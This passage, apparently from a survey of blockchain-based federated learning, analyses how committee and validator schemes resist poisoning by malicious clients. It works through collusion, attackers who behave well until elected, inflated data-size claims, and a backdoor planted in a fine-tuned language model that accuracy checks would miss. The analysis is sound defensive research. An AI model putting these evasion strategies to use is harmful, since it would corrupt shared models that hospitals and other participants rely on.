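Noise is probably the easiest attack for an accuracy test to catch, and Li, Chen and colleagues did not test sign flips, label flips or backdoors. The colluding members also raised only their accomplices' scores, when they could have lowered other clients' scores too. If three honest members give an honest update 62%, 81% and 84%, two colluders who report 0% can lower its median from 81% to 62%. The client could then miss out on its reward and a seat on the next committee.

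### Attackers who behave well until they are elected

Li, Chen and colleagues argue that if more than half of the $M$ members of BFLC's first committee are honest, no malicious node can ever enter a later one. A malicious update needs the support of more than $M/2$ committee members. Members are the highest scorers of the previous round, so malicious clients could have won their seats only if a malicious majority on the previous committee had supported their updates. That majority would have needed a malicious majority before it, and so on back to the first committee.

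This holds only if malicious clients always send malicious updates. An attacker who trains honestly for a few rounds gets good scores from honest members and can win a seat without accomplices.

In a separate analysis of this case, Li, Chen and colleagues assume that all clients perform about equally well, which makes the election equivalent to a random draw. They calculate that, with 1,000 participating nodes, attackers have an appreciable chance of taking more than half of the seats only if more than half of the nodes are malicious.

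Electing committee members by score is meant to differ from drawing them at random. Attackers can score above average by pooling their data or training for longer, while honest clients with unusual data may score below average. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are attackers with ordinary data, and 45 of the 70 honest clients have data unusual enough to keep them out of the top ranks. The attackers then compete with only 25 honest clients, so they make up about 55% of the clients with a realistic chance of election, despite being 30% of all clients.

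Once attackers have a majority on one committee, they can keep it. They control the median score, so they can give their accomplices the highest scores and make them the majority on the next committee. With 18 seats, ten attackers on the committee can alternate with ten more among the clients in training for as long as both groups stay active. The induction now works in the attackers' favour, because honest clients need the support of a malicious committee to get back in.

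Li, Chen and colleagues point out that participants can always return to an earlier model, since the chain stores all of them. But somebody has to notice the attack first. Participants would soon notice a model ruined by noise, while a backdoor could stay in place for a long time. The experiments did not include attackers who behave well at first.

### When an honest update scores badly

Accuracy tests can also reject useful updates. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model to read X-rays, and 70% of all their patients are adults. Most of the hospitals treat few children, so 90% of the scans in a typical hospital's test set come from adults. Three clients send updates. Hospital A treats mostly adults, hospital B treats only children, and client C is an attacker who has mislabelled children's scans. The table gives the accuracy of the current model and of the model after each update.

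| | Adults' scans | Children's scans | Typical hospital's test set | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| After A's update | 91% | 60% | 87.9% | 81.7% |
| After B's update | 84% | 85% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| After C's update | 90% | 40% | 85.0% | 75.0% |

B's update helps patients the most, but a typical hospital gives it the lowest score, below the attacker's. That hospital's test set has too few children's scans for the large improvement on them to outweigh the small loss on adults' scans.

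BFLC's median does not correct this, because it treats the one informative report as an outlier. On a committee of four typical hospitals and one children's hospital, the children's hospital gives C's update 40% and the other four give it 85%, so the median is 85%. B's median is lower, at 84.1%.

The error can also repeat, because a children's hospital with low scores does not get onto the committee, and the next committee will again know little about children. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that election by score may make the uneven distribution of data worse. Elsewhere they describe elected clients' "gregarious" data as an advantage, by which they seem to mean data similar to other clients'.

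*A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* adds that local test sets are often small. With 100 scans and a true accuracy of 87%, the measured accuracy typically varies by about three percentage points by chance, which is as large as the gap between B's update and the current model. Testing both models on the same scans reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. The survey recommends using accuracy tests as one stage of a defence, for example to remove clearly harmful updates before robust aggregation.

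### BytoChain's Proof-of-Accuracy

BFLC's committee members test every update, which takes time. In *Byzantine Resistant Secure Blockchained Federated Learning at the Edge*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that testing each model separately causes an intolerable delay. They say that existing systems therefore try to select the models most likely to be honest and do not identify the attackers. Their system, BytoChain, adds nodes called verifiers that test updates in parallel. If one test takes two seconds, a single node needs two minutes to test 60 updates, while six verifiers splitting them equally need 20 seconds. The drawback is that fewer nodes examine each update.

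According to the survey, BytoChain tests accuracy twice. A verifier first tests each update on a small validation set and discards it if accuracy drops by more than a limit called the Accuracy Oscillation Threshold. A miner then chooses enough of the remaining updates to fill a block and proposes the average with the best accuracy as the next global model.

The other miners decide whether to accept the block by a consensus rule called Proof-of-Accuracy, which has three conditions. First, the proposed model must itself satisfy the Accuracy Oscillation Threshold. Second, the accuracies that different miners measure for it may not differ by more than the Accuracy Deviation Threshold. Third, the model must be the average of the updates that the block lists. Miners check this with a homomorphic hash, which does a similar job to Biscotti's commitments, so they don't have to download the updates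 from off-chain storage.

Both thresholds are difficult to set when data are non-IID. In the hospital example, the update from B, the children's hospital, lowers accuracy at a typical hospital by 2.9 percentage points, and the attacker's lowers it by 2.0. A limit of 2.5 points would admit only the attacker's update, and any limit loose enough to admit B's would admit both. For the second threshold, the model with A's update is 87.9% accurate at a typical hospital but only 60% accurate at a children's hospital, so honest miners there would reject it unless the limit were about 28 points. A limit that loose would let a dishonest miner exaggerate its model's accuracy by almost as much. The survey also lists sensitivity to the two thresholds as a limitation of BytoChain.

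Giving honest nodes the same test data is one way to stop them from disagreeing. *Proof of Reasoning for Privacy Enhanced Federated Blockchain Learning at the Edge* (2026) ranks models by accuracy on shared, encoded inputs as part of consensus, and discards the worst or ranks them low. Shared inputs make scores comparable, but if the inputs are unrepresentative (for example, if nine tenths come from adults), every node could agree on the wrong ranking.

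Li, Yu and colleagues analyse how BytoChain can mitigate five types of attack, and they present simulations as evidence that it is effective. They leave backdoors and attacks on privacy and confidentiality as open issues.

### BRFL: testing clusters of updates

Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *BRFL*, reduce the number of tests by grouping similar models and testing only the average of each group. They measure similarity with the Pearson correlation between two models' parameter lists $a$ and $b$,

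$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{\sigma_a \sigma_b}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

Spectral clustering then groups similar models by treating them as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar models, and cutting the network where the links are weak. The aggregating nodes average the models in each cluster, test each averaged model on their own data and average the accuracies they measure. The averaged model with the highest mean accuracy becomes the new global model.

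In the experiments, two aggregating nodes sorted ten models into two clusters, so they needed four accuracy tests instead of the 20 required to test every model. With 1,000 models in two clusters, they would still need only four tests, but would first have to compute 499,500 correlations. Li, Xia and colleagues measured how much storage the chain uses, but not how much computing time clustering saves.

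The experiments trained classifiers for 100 rounds on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Five of the twelve clients were malicious, so when two honest clients aggregated, half of the ten that trained were malicious. The attackers either added noise to their updates or flipped the updates' signs and enlarged them. The baselines were Krum, the median, the mean and Clipped Clustering, which limits the size of updates to stop attackers from amplifying them.

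BRFL did best in nearly every combination of dataset, data distribution and attack, although Krum also did well on IID MNIST under sign flips. On non-IID MNIST with sign flips, all four baselines stayed below 50% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data and noise, Krum stayed above 80%, slightly behind BRFL, while the other three baselines were below 50%. With non-IID data and sign flips, the median baseline reached 70% and the mean baseline stayed at 10%.

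Krum and the median cannot tolerate this share of attackers even in theory, whereas an honest aggregator with labelled data can still tell the two groups apart by testing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labelled data helps but, like Biscotti's, not that the blockchain does. Li, Xia and colleagues reported no results for smaller shares of attackers, where the baselines could have worked.

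BRFL tests each cluster's average, so a whole cluster passes or fails together. If several children's hospitals send similar models, those models may form their own cluster, and BRFL will discard them all if the other cluster scores better. Correlation also ignores size. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) have a correlation of exactly 1, so if an attacker multiplies an honest model by ten, the result will land in the honest cluster and distort its average. The aggregators must then accept the distorted average or reject the honest models along with the attacker's.

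BRFL also uses the Pearson correlation to choose which clients aggregate in the next round. It picks those whose last local models correlate best with the last global model and, like BFLC, lets nobody serve twice in a row. Malicious clients rarely became aggregators in the experiments. Li, Xia and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the start of training, when the first selection is random and the global model is still poor.

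But these attackers sent noisy or reversed models, which correlate poorly with the global model. An attacker who wanted a committee seat could return the current global model without training it. Late in training, honest clients' changes roughly cancel, so the new global model is often closer to the old one than to any client's model. The untrained copy could then rank above all the honest models.

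With only two aggregators, one such attacker can decide a round, because BRFL averages the accuracies they report. Suppose the honest aggregator measures 90% for the honest cluster and 10% for the malicious one, and the attacker reports 0% and 100%. The mean scores are then 45% and 55%, so the malicious cluster's averaged model becomes the global model. If there were a third, honest aggregator with the same measurements, and BRFL used the median as BFLC does, the scores would be 90% and 10%, and the false report would not change the result.

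## VBFL: validator votes and stake-based block selection

Chen, Asif and colleagues proposed VBFL in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*, which also describes in some detail an accuracy test that failed. VBFL assigns roles at random in every round and uses past performance to decide whose block to accept and which devices to blacklist. BFLC and BRFL instead choose their committees by how well clients did in the previous round, so an attacker who does well once can help judge everyone's updates.

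### One round of VBFL

In each round, every device is a client, a validator or a miner. (The paper calls the clients workers.) A round has five steps:

1. Each client trains the current global model on its own data and calculates the reward it expects. It signs both and sends them to a random validator.
2. The validators pass the updates on to one another, so that each can test all of them. Each validator votes positive or negative on every update and sends its signed votes to a miner.
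3. The miners exchange the votes. Each miner writes the tallies and the expected rewards into a block of its own, then hashes and signs it. There is no puzzle to solve.
4. The miners exchange blocks and pick the one from the miner with the most stake. The other devices download that block.
5. Every device averages the updates that have at least as many positive votes as negative ones, and adds the rewards to its record of everybody's stake. A client whose update fails the vote earns nothing. After enough consecutive failures (six in the experiments), the other devices blacklist it.

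Chen and colleagues give an example with two clients, three validators and two miners. Validators 1 and 3 vote for the first client's update and validator 2 votes against it, while all three vote against the second client's update. Both miners record tallies of 2–1 and 0–3. Miner 2 has more stake, so its block is selected. The first client's update becomes the new global model, and the second client gets no reward.

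If all messages arrive, honest miners write the same block, so it doesn't matter whose block wins. But a dishonest winner can change the result. For example, if miner 2 wins with a block that leaves out the two positive votes for the first client, the tally becomes 0–1 and the only good update of the round is lost. Signatures prevent a miner from inventing votes, but not from omitting them. In PBFT the other nodes would have to approve the block, whereas VBFL relies on the miner with the most stake to be honest. Its security therefore depends on how devices earn stake, which depends on whether the validators vote correctly.

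### An accuracy test that honest clients failed

Chen and colleagues first tried a test similar to BytoChain's, in which a validator votes against an update if it lowers accuracy on the validator's own test data by more than a set limit. They ran it with 20 devices, three of which added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to their updates, and tried limits such as 1, 10 and 20 percentage points. The test could not reliably identify the malicious devices, because the accuracy drops grew over time for all devices and their size had almost no relation to whether a device was honest.

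To find out why, they ran plain federated learning with 20 honest devices and tracked accuracy through each local epoch, or pass over the data. Accuracy peaked just after the devices averaged their models, fell sharply during the first epoch of local training, and was still well below the peak after all five epochs. A sharp drop in accuracy was therefore a normal effect of honest training. Each device had only 3,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, so its model probably adapted to the peculiarities of those images, which averaging then cancelled out.

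In the replacement test, the validator first trains the global model on its own data for one epoch. It then calculates

$$d = A(\text{validator's model after one epoch}) - A(\text{client's update})$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the validator's test data, and votes against the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold. Both models have gone through the drop, so it largely cancels. Suppose the global model is 95% accurate, the validator's own model falls to 88%, an honest update scores 87% and a noisy one 60%. The first test would record a drop of eight percentage points for the honest client. The second gives differences of 1 and 28 points, which are easy to tell apart.

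Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by logging $d$ for every pair of validator and client over 30 rounds. They set it at 0.08, or eight percentage points, because most of the malicious clients' values were above that, and used it in the main experiments, which had the same number of devices and the same attack. They could choose the threshold this way only because they knew which clients were malicious, which validators in a real network would not know. They suggest that validators could learn a threshold from their own earlier rounds as clients, but leave this to future work.

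*Robust softmax aggregation on blockchain based federated learning with convergence guarantee* (2023) criticises the hard threshold and the use of IID data. The two problems are related, because the validator's own model is only a fair benchmark if its data resemble the client's. Suppose a validator trains and tests only on the digits 0 to 4. One epoch of training improves its model on these digits, but an honest client with only the digits 5 to 9 returns a model that has become worse at them. The difference could easily exceed eight points, so non-IID data may make the second test harder for honest clients to pass than the first.

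### Stake earned by training

If a client trains for $e$ epochs on $n$ examples, its reward is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} e \times n \times r & \text{if positive votes} \ge \text{negative votes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the unit of reward. A validator earns one unit for each client's signature it checks and another for each vote it casts. A miner earns one unit for each validator's message it checks. A device's stake is the sum of everything it has earned.

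In the experiments, $r$ was 1 and each client trained for five epochs on 3,000 images, so an accepted update earned 15,000 units. With twelve clients and five validators, a validator could earn at most 24 units in a round and a miner at most 60. Almost all stake therefore comes from accepted training. Chen and colleagues intended this because they regard validation and mining as obligations.

However, the client calculates its own reward, and the validators' votes depend only on accuracy. VBFL has no step that checks how many examples a client has or how many epochs it trained for. A client with 3,000 images could train honestly, send a good update and lie about the rest:

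| What the client declares | Reward for one accepted update |
|---|---|
| 3,000 images, 5 epochs (the truth) | 15,000 |
| 30,000 images, 5 epochs | 150,000 |
| 3,000 images, 50 epochs | 150,000 |
| 1,000,000 images, 5 epochs | 5,000,000 |

An honest device that trains in 60 of 100 rounds earns about 900,000 units. A device that exaggerates its image count tenfold earns as much in six rounds, and one that declares a million images immediately overtakes every other device. From then on, its block wins whenever it is a miner, which happens in about 15 of 100 rounds when three of the 20 devices are miners. In each of those rounds, it decides which votes count. The accuracy test doesn't prevent this because the update itself is sound.

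VBFL took the idea for its rewards from BlockFL, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) describe in *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning*. BlockFL also rewards clients in proportion to their data, and Kim and colleagues warn that a dishonest device may inflate the number of examples it declares. BlockFL's miners therefore compare that number with the time the device spent computing. To make the times trustworthy, Kim and colleagues suggest Intel's software guard extensions, which run a program in a protected part of the processor. VBFL could adopt this check, though it would then have to trust the hardware. Computing time is also only indirect evidence of how much data a client has, because a slow phone can take as long over a few images as a fast one does over many, and a client could train on ten copies of the same image.

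False data sizes can also harm the model itself. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2021 survey, showed this with 20 clients on CIFAR-10. Honest clients trained on 2,500 images each, while attackers trained on 100 but claimed about as many as the honest clients, so their updates had equal weight. With eight attackers, this reduced accuracy by about 20%, even when the server used Multi-Krum or FABA, another distance-based filter. Label flips and sign flips reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5% under the same filters. Zeno, a defence that tests how well updates perform, worked better when there were many attackers, so VBFL's votes might also catch the worst of these updates. But a poor update within eight points of the validator's own model would pass and earn the full reward.

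### VBFL's experiments

Chen and colleagues split the MNIST training images equally and at random among 20 devices. Each round had 12 clients, five validators and three miners, and each run lasted 100 rounds. Without attackers, and with a threshold so loose that every update passed, VBFL was as accurate as plain federated learning, even though only 12 devices trained in each round instead of 20.

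With three malicious devices adding noise, VBFL reached 87% accuracy. This was 7.4 times the accuracy of plain federated learning, which must therefore have fallen to about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. VBFL was still about 10 percentage points less accurate than training without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the model never properly learning the 15% of training images held by the malicious devices. This is doubtful, because the other 17 devices had 51,000 images of the same kind. It seems more likely that some noisy updates passed the vote, since most but not all of the malicious values in the logs exceeded the threshold of 0.08.

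In another test, malicious devices reversed their votes whenever they were validators, and accuracy hardly changed. This was a weak test, because the three malicious devices could outvote the honest validators only if all three were among the five validators at once. If roles are random, this happens in fewer than one round in 100. In such a round, no malicious device is left to submit a noisy update, so the most they could do is vote down the honest devices' updates.

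Chen and colleagues compared choosing the miner by stake with choosing it by proof of work. In three runs with stake, no malicious device won the right to supply the block. In two runs with proof of work, at different difficulties, malicious devices won 6 and 10 of the 100 rounds. The stake result follows from the attack they chose, because devices that send noise every time they train almost never earn the 15,000 units and so accumulate little stake. An attacker that trained honestly at first would build up stake like any other device, even without lying about its data.

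Every device used the full MNIST test set, so all validators measured the same accuracy for a given update and differed only in their one-epoch models. In practice, validators would have smaller, more varied test sets and would disagree more. Chen and colleagues also measured the final accuracy on the same images that the validators had used to select updates.

The VBFL paper compares its method only with plain averaging. Its experiments had three attackers among 20 clients, well below the number that Krum or the median can tolerate. Fantastyc's median kept 96.3% accuracy on handwritten digits with a fifth of the clients malicious. That figure is not directly comparable with VBFL's 87%, because the data and the attack were different, but VBFL's result gives no reason to think that voting works better than a median.

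### Voting on a whole aggregate

In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) have validators vote on the average of all the updates in a round instead of on each one. They took the idea partly from *The Resistance*, a board game in which players vote to expose spies. Smart contracts run the voting and hold the deposits, so the scheme works on any blockchain that supports smart contracts.

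In the experiments, five randomly chosen clients out of 50 trained in each round, and the other 45 acted as validators. Each validator tests the averaged model on its own private data and accepts it if

$$s_t \ge (1-\epsilon)\, s_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the new score, $s_{t-1}$ the score in the previous round and $\epsilon$ the tolerance, which was 0.05. A validator that measured 80% in the previous round therefore accepts anything from 76% upwards. If more than half of the validators accept, the average becomes the global model. Otherwise the model stays as it was. Because each score is compared only with the one before, a slow decline can pass. Ten accepted rounds that each lower accuracy by 4% would take a model from 90% to about 60%.

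Everybody who trains or votes must first deposit a fixed number of tokens, and the vote decides who gets them back:

| | If the majority accepts | If the majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Clients that trained | Keep their deposits and share any that earlier clients lost | All lose their deposits |
| Validators who accepted | Keep their deposits and share the minority's | Lose their deposits |
| Validators who rejected | Lose their deposits | Keep their deposits and share the minority's |

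Taking a deposit as a penalty is called slashing. Anyone who can no longer afford the deposit has to leave for good. FLock, a company that helped fund the research, uses similar rules in its product FL Alliance. According to its documentation, every client that trained in a round loses its stake if the vote is negative (*4. Rewards*), and training then resumes from the last model that passed (*3. FL Aggregation and Evaluation*).

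Dong and colleagues tested the scheme on predicting loan defaults, with the data divided at random, and on recognising ten diseases in chest X-rays, with non-IID data. Malicious clients trained on wrong labels but kept their parameters close to the last global model. The table gives accuracy for the loans and the area under the ROC curve for the X-rays. This area is the chance that the model ranks a random scan with a disease above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

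| Malicious clients | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, plain averaging | 96.3% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 70.9% |
| Loans, with voting and slashing | 96.5% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| X-rays, plain averaging | 0.677 | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.483 |
| X-rays, with voting and slashing | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 97.5% on the loans and 0.695 on the X-rays. Voting made little difference when 10% of clients were malicious but a large difference when 40% were. As with VBFL, Dong and colleagues did not compare their method with a median or Krum. They write that no suitable blockchain-based system existed to compare with, but neither of these rules needs a blockchain.

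In these runs, malicious clients sent bad updates but voted honestly. Dong and colleagues justify this with a separate test, in which malicious validators lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds, and with a proof that dishonest voting does not pay. Let $r$ be the malicious share of the validators and $\gamma$ the deposit. A dishonest voter loses $\gamma$ if $r$ is below one half, and gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$ if it is above. Averaged over all values of $r$, the return is

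$$-\int_0^{0.5} \gamma\, dr + \int_{0.5}^1 \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\, dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

This calculation treats every value of $r$ as equally likely and assumes that attackers vote dishonestly even when they are sure to lose. Colluding attackers could count their seats first and vote dishonestly only when they have a majority. With three of five seats, each would gain two thirds of a deposit. The number of validators protected the experiments, because even 20 malicious clients could never have a majority among 45. The proof also assumes that attackers care about tokens, so it does not cover an attacker who is willing to lose them to damage the model.

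### When slashing punishes honest participants

A vote on the average cannot identify the client that corrupted it, so if the validators reject the result, the honest clients lose their deposits too. If 15 of the 50 clients are malicious and five train in each round, 85% of rounds include at least one malicious client, and on average 3.5 of the five are honest. Each client started with 64 tokens, and the deposit in the X-ray experiment was 32, so two rejected rounds could use up all of an honest client's tokens. Dong and colleagues found that large deposits could shorten honest clients' time in the system when there were many attackers.

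Bad updates can also go unnoticed if the average that includes them is still good. In a run with few malicious clients, the first rejection did not come until around round 32. If five of the 50 clients were malicious, about 13 of the first 31 rounds would have included at least one of them. Any attackers in those rounds got their deposits back.

Honest validators with unusual data face a different risk. In the earlier hospital example, an attacker's update leaves accuracy on adults' scans at 90% but lowers it on children's scans from 60% to 40%. Suppose four typical hospitals and one children's hospital vote on the updated model. The typical hospitals accept it because their accuracy falls only from 87% to 85%, which is within the tolerance. The children's hospital correctly rejects it and loses its deposit to the other four, while the attacker keeps its own. After a few such votes, the children's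 hospital has to leave unless it starts voting with the majority regardless of its own data.

Slashing is therefore most dangerous to honest participants when a minority has data that the majority lacks and the harm falls mainly on that minority. The X-ray experiment did not test this case because every client had examples of all ten diseases. Statistical rules can also neglect unusual clients, though a median does not take their deposits or expel them. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) found that a median weighted by data size gave a Swiss client no influence on a heart-disease model, even without an attack.

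FLock's later design makes the penalty gradual. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, have validators score each submitted model, and average the scores weighted by stake. A validator's pay for scoring a model is proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda \Delta}\, s^{\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between its score and the average, $s$ is its stake, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set how much each matters. If the five hospitals have equal stakes and score the attacker's model at 85% (four times) and 40%, the average is 76%. With $\lambda = 10$, the children's hospital earns about one fifteenth of what each of the others does. It can stay in the system, but it still pays for being right.

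Cheng and colleagues used FLock to fine-tune a language model with 72 billion parameters on data from eight simulated government agencies, one of which tried to plant a backdoor. Within 40 rounds, the backdoor worked almost 90% of the time under plain averaging and two other undefended methods. With FLock, its success rate stayed near zero for all 200 rounds. Cheng and colleagues credit the validators with rejecting the malicious updates but do not explain which test revealed them. The attacker had designed the backdoor to leave the model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, largely unchanged, so measuring only ordinary accuracy should have given validators little reason to reject it.

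## Proof of Federated Learning and Resilient Federated Chain: pools that compete on accuracy

The validators in VBFL and in the scheme by Dong and colleagues need a threshold to decide whether a model is good enough. A system with several candidate models can pick the best one instead. Proof of Federated Learning (PoFL) does this by dividing the clients into separate pools. Each pool trains its own model, and the pool with the most accurate model adds the next block.

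### Training models instead of solving puzzles

*Proof of Federated Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes PoFL to save energy rather than to stop attacks. Miners would train models that somebody needs instead of solving proof-of-work puzzles. Bitcoin miners already join pools, in which a manager combines the members' computing power and shares out the reward. The manager and members resemble the server and clients in federated learning.

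PoFL has five steps:

1. A requester, meaning anyone who wants a model, posts a task and a reward on a central platform. The platform picks the task with the highest reward.
2. In each pool, the members train on private data and send encrypted updates to the manager, who combines them. The pool repeats this for as many rounds as the deadline allows.
3. The manager measures the finished model's accuracy on the requester's test data and publishes it in a block, along with what other nodes need to check it.
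4. The other nodes sort the blocks by claimed accuracy and check the highest claim first. If it is true, that pool wins. Otherwise they check the next one.
5. The winning pool gives the model to the requester, collects the reward and adds its block to the chain.

A replacement for the hash puzzle must be hard to solve but easy to check. Training a model takes a long time, but Qu and colleagues found that a node could test one on 10,000 examples in about 1.7 seconds.

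Competing on accuracy changes who controls the chain. With proof of work, a pool with a tenth of the computing power wins about a tenth of the blocks. In PoFL, the pool with the best data could win nearly all of them. Bitcoin's argument that honest miners stay ahead if they have most of the computing power therefore does not apply to PoFL.

### Keeping the test data from the pools

A pool that obtains the test data can train on it and win with a model that works badly on other data. A pool could also copy a rival's model and change it slightly. Qu and colleagues therefore keep the test data and the models secret. The requester encrypts the test examples in a way that still allows arithmetic on them. The pool computes the first layer of its network on the encrypted values, adds a random number to each result and sends the results to the requester, who decrypts them and sends them back. The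 pool subtracts its random numbers and computes the other layers as usual. A second protocol compares the predicted labels with the true ones and reveals only the number of matches.

The first of these protocols seems to leak the test data. After subtracting its random numbers, the pool knows

$$z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j + b_k$$

for every node $k$ in the layer, where the $a_j$ are the secret values of a test example. The pool chose the weights $w_{kj}$ and $b_k$ itself, so each $z_k$ gives it a linear equation for the secret values. In the network that Qu and colleagues use to estimate costs, an example has 256 values and the next layer has 16 nodes, so one accuracy test yields 16 equations. They want pools to measure accuracy after every epoch. Since the weights change each time, 16 tests would normally give a pool enough equations to reconstruct the example.

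*A Platform-Free Proof of Federated Learning Consensus Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchains* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses hashes and deadlines instead. It also removes the central platform, which could break down or leak a task early to favoured pools. The requester publishes the task on the blockchain together with the hash of the test set. Each pool then publishes the hash of its finished model before a deadline. After the deadline, the requester releases the test set and the pools upload their models. The hashes show that neither the test set nor the models have changed since they were published. A requester who withholds the test set loses the deposited reward. Validators all test the models on the same data, so honest ones should arrive at the same ranking and can vote on it.

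This works only once per test set, because afterwards everyone has the data. A system that selects a model in every round would need new test data each time. Splitting 10,000 images over 100 rounds would leave 100 per round, too few to tell two good models apart reliably.

### Pools as a defence

García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, used PoFL's pools to defend against malicious clients. In their version, the pools compete after every round of training. Each pool's miner fetches the global model from the chain, sends it to the pool's clients and combines their updates into a candidate. The candidate with the highest accuracy on a public validation set becomes the next global model.

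Clients send updates only to their own miner, so a malicious client can spoil only one candidate. Suppose three pools' candidates score 96%, 95% and 10%. The third loses, so the attack doesn't affect the global model, however large the malicious update was.

This fails if every pool contains an attacker, so KFC also runs Krum inside each pool. In the KFC experiments, García-Márquez and colleagues used two or three pools and set aside 20% of the test data for validation. Their 2026 system, Resilient Federated Chain (RFC), generalises the design to any aggregation rule $\mathcal{R}$ and any selection metric $\mathcal{E}$. If $\hat{L}_{i,j}^t$ is the model from client $j$ of pool $i$ in round $t$, the pool's candidate and the new global model are

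$$L_i^t = \mathcal{R}\big(\{\hat{L}_{i,j}^t\}_j\big), \qquad L^t = \text{the candidate } L_i^t \text{ with the best } \mathcal{E}(L_i^t)$$

García-Márquez and colleagues point out that accuracy is a poor metric when some classes are rare. A different metric could also help in the earlier hospital example, where the update from children's hospital B scored lowest on a typical hospital's test set. If the metric were the mean of the accuracies on adults' and children's scans, B's update would score 84.5%, hospital A's 75.5% and the attacker's 65%. The validation set would need enough children's scans, marked as such. The RFC experiments tried only accuracy and loss as metrics.

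García-Márquez and colleagues describe the redundancy of pools as "a probabilistic guarantee of Byzantine Fault Tolerance", but do not calculate the probability. If a system divides 75 clients at random into three equal pools, two attackers always leave at least one pool free of attackers. Three attackers reach all three pools in 23% of rounds, and eight attackers do so in about 90%. Pools that average their updates are therefore reliable only against a handful of attackers. Having more pools would help, but each would have fewer clients, and only the winning pool's clients contribute to the new model. With three pools, two thirds of the training in each round is discarded even if nobody attacks.

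### Label flips with and without pools

To test RFC, García-Márquez and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, the EMNIST handwritten digits, and Celeba-S, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity is smiling. In Celeba-S, each client has pictures of only one person. They divided the images in each of the other datasets among 200 clients. Training lasted 100 rounds. In each round, 75 clients made ten passes over their data.

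They tested four aggregation rules with and without pools: FedAvg, Krum, Bulyan and a rule they call GeoMed, after the geometric median. FedAvg with pools is PoFL. Their version of Bulyan averages the five updates with the best Krum scores and omits Bulyan's usual second step, which handles each parameter separately. GeoMed returns the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, which is always the one closest to the plain average. Colluding attackers can move that average, so the rule lacks the protection of a true geometric median.

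Attackers either flipped labels or planted a backdoor. They were in a single pool in one scenario and in every pool in the other. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the label-flip attack. Where it gives a range, the range covers two versions of the experiment, one selecting candidates by accuracy and the other by loss.

| | No attackers | Attackers in one pool | Attackers in every pool |
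|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg without pools | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| FedAvg with pools (PoFL) | 96% | 96% | 11–16% |
| Krum without pools | 83–84% | 82–84% | 84% |
| Krum with pools | 83–84% | 84% | 84% |
| Bulyan without pools | 80–81% | 82–83% | 83–84% |
| Bulyan with pools | 80% | 79–80% | 80% |
| GeoMed without pools | 84% | 84% | 83–84% |
| GeoMed with pools | 84% | 84% | 84–85% |

When only one pool contains attackers, PoFL is by far the best because it discards the bad candidate and still averages the updates of many honest clients. Krum keeps the update of a single client, who has only 250 images, so its accuracy stays around 84% even without an attack. With attackers in one pool, running Krum inside the pools gives about 12 percentage points lower accuracy than PoFL.

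When every pool contains attackers, PoFL does little better than guessing, while Krum reaches the same 84% accuracy with and without pools. On this dataset, the aggregation rule provides all the protection. A miner could perhaps combine the strengths of averaging and Krum by submitting a candidate from each and letting the accuracy test choose between them, but RFC uses one rule at a time.

PoFL's failure was less severe on the simpler images. With attackers in every pool, its final accuracy was 79–83% on Fashion-MNIST and 94–95% on EMNIST, compared with 86–88% and 97% for Krum with pools. On Celeba-S, PoFL's accuracy fell to 51–52%, about the same as guessing between two classes, while Krum with pools reached 89%.

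The FedAvg baseline is weak on CIFAR-10. Its final loss was NaN (not a number), which means the model had broken down numerically. García-Márquez and colleagues suspect that the network's normalisation layers were the cause. A simple limit on the size of updates might have prevented the breakdown without pools or Krum.

The results also show how much chance can affect the outcome. Without pools there are no candidates to choose from, so the selection metric makes no difference, and García-Márquez and colleagues treat the two attack scenarios as equivalent. Each rule's four label-flip results without pools are therefore repeats of the same experiment. Krum's four results on CIFAR-10 lie within two percentage points of one another, but FedAvg's on EMNIST are 11%, 19%, 98% and 65%.

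Small differences between rules therefore mean little. On Celeba-S with selection by loss, Krum and Bulyan both finished one percentage point higher without pools. This contradicts the claim by García-Márquez and colleagues that RFC consistently outperforms the original rules in every variant when there are no attackers.

Pools could in principle help Krum when attackers are in the majority. Suppose 45 of 75 clients are malicious, with 20 in each of two pools and five in the third. Without pools, Krum offers no guarantee, because it can tolerate at most 36 attackers among 75 clients. The third pool, however, has only five attackers among 25 clients, which is within Krum's limit, and an honest accuracy test would select that pool's candidate. Random assignment would almost never produce such an uneven split. The experiments ensured that at least one pool met the aggregation rule's conditions,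 but Krum also succeeded without pools, so they do not show this advantage.

### Where pools lowered the loss

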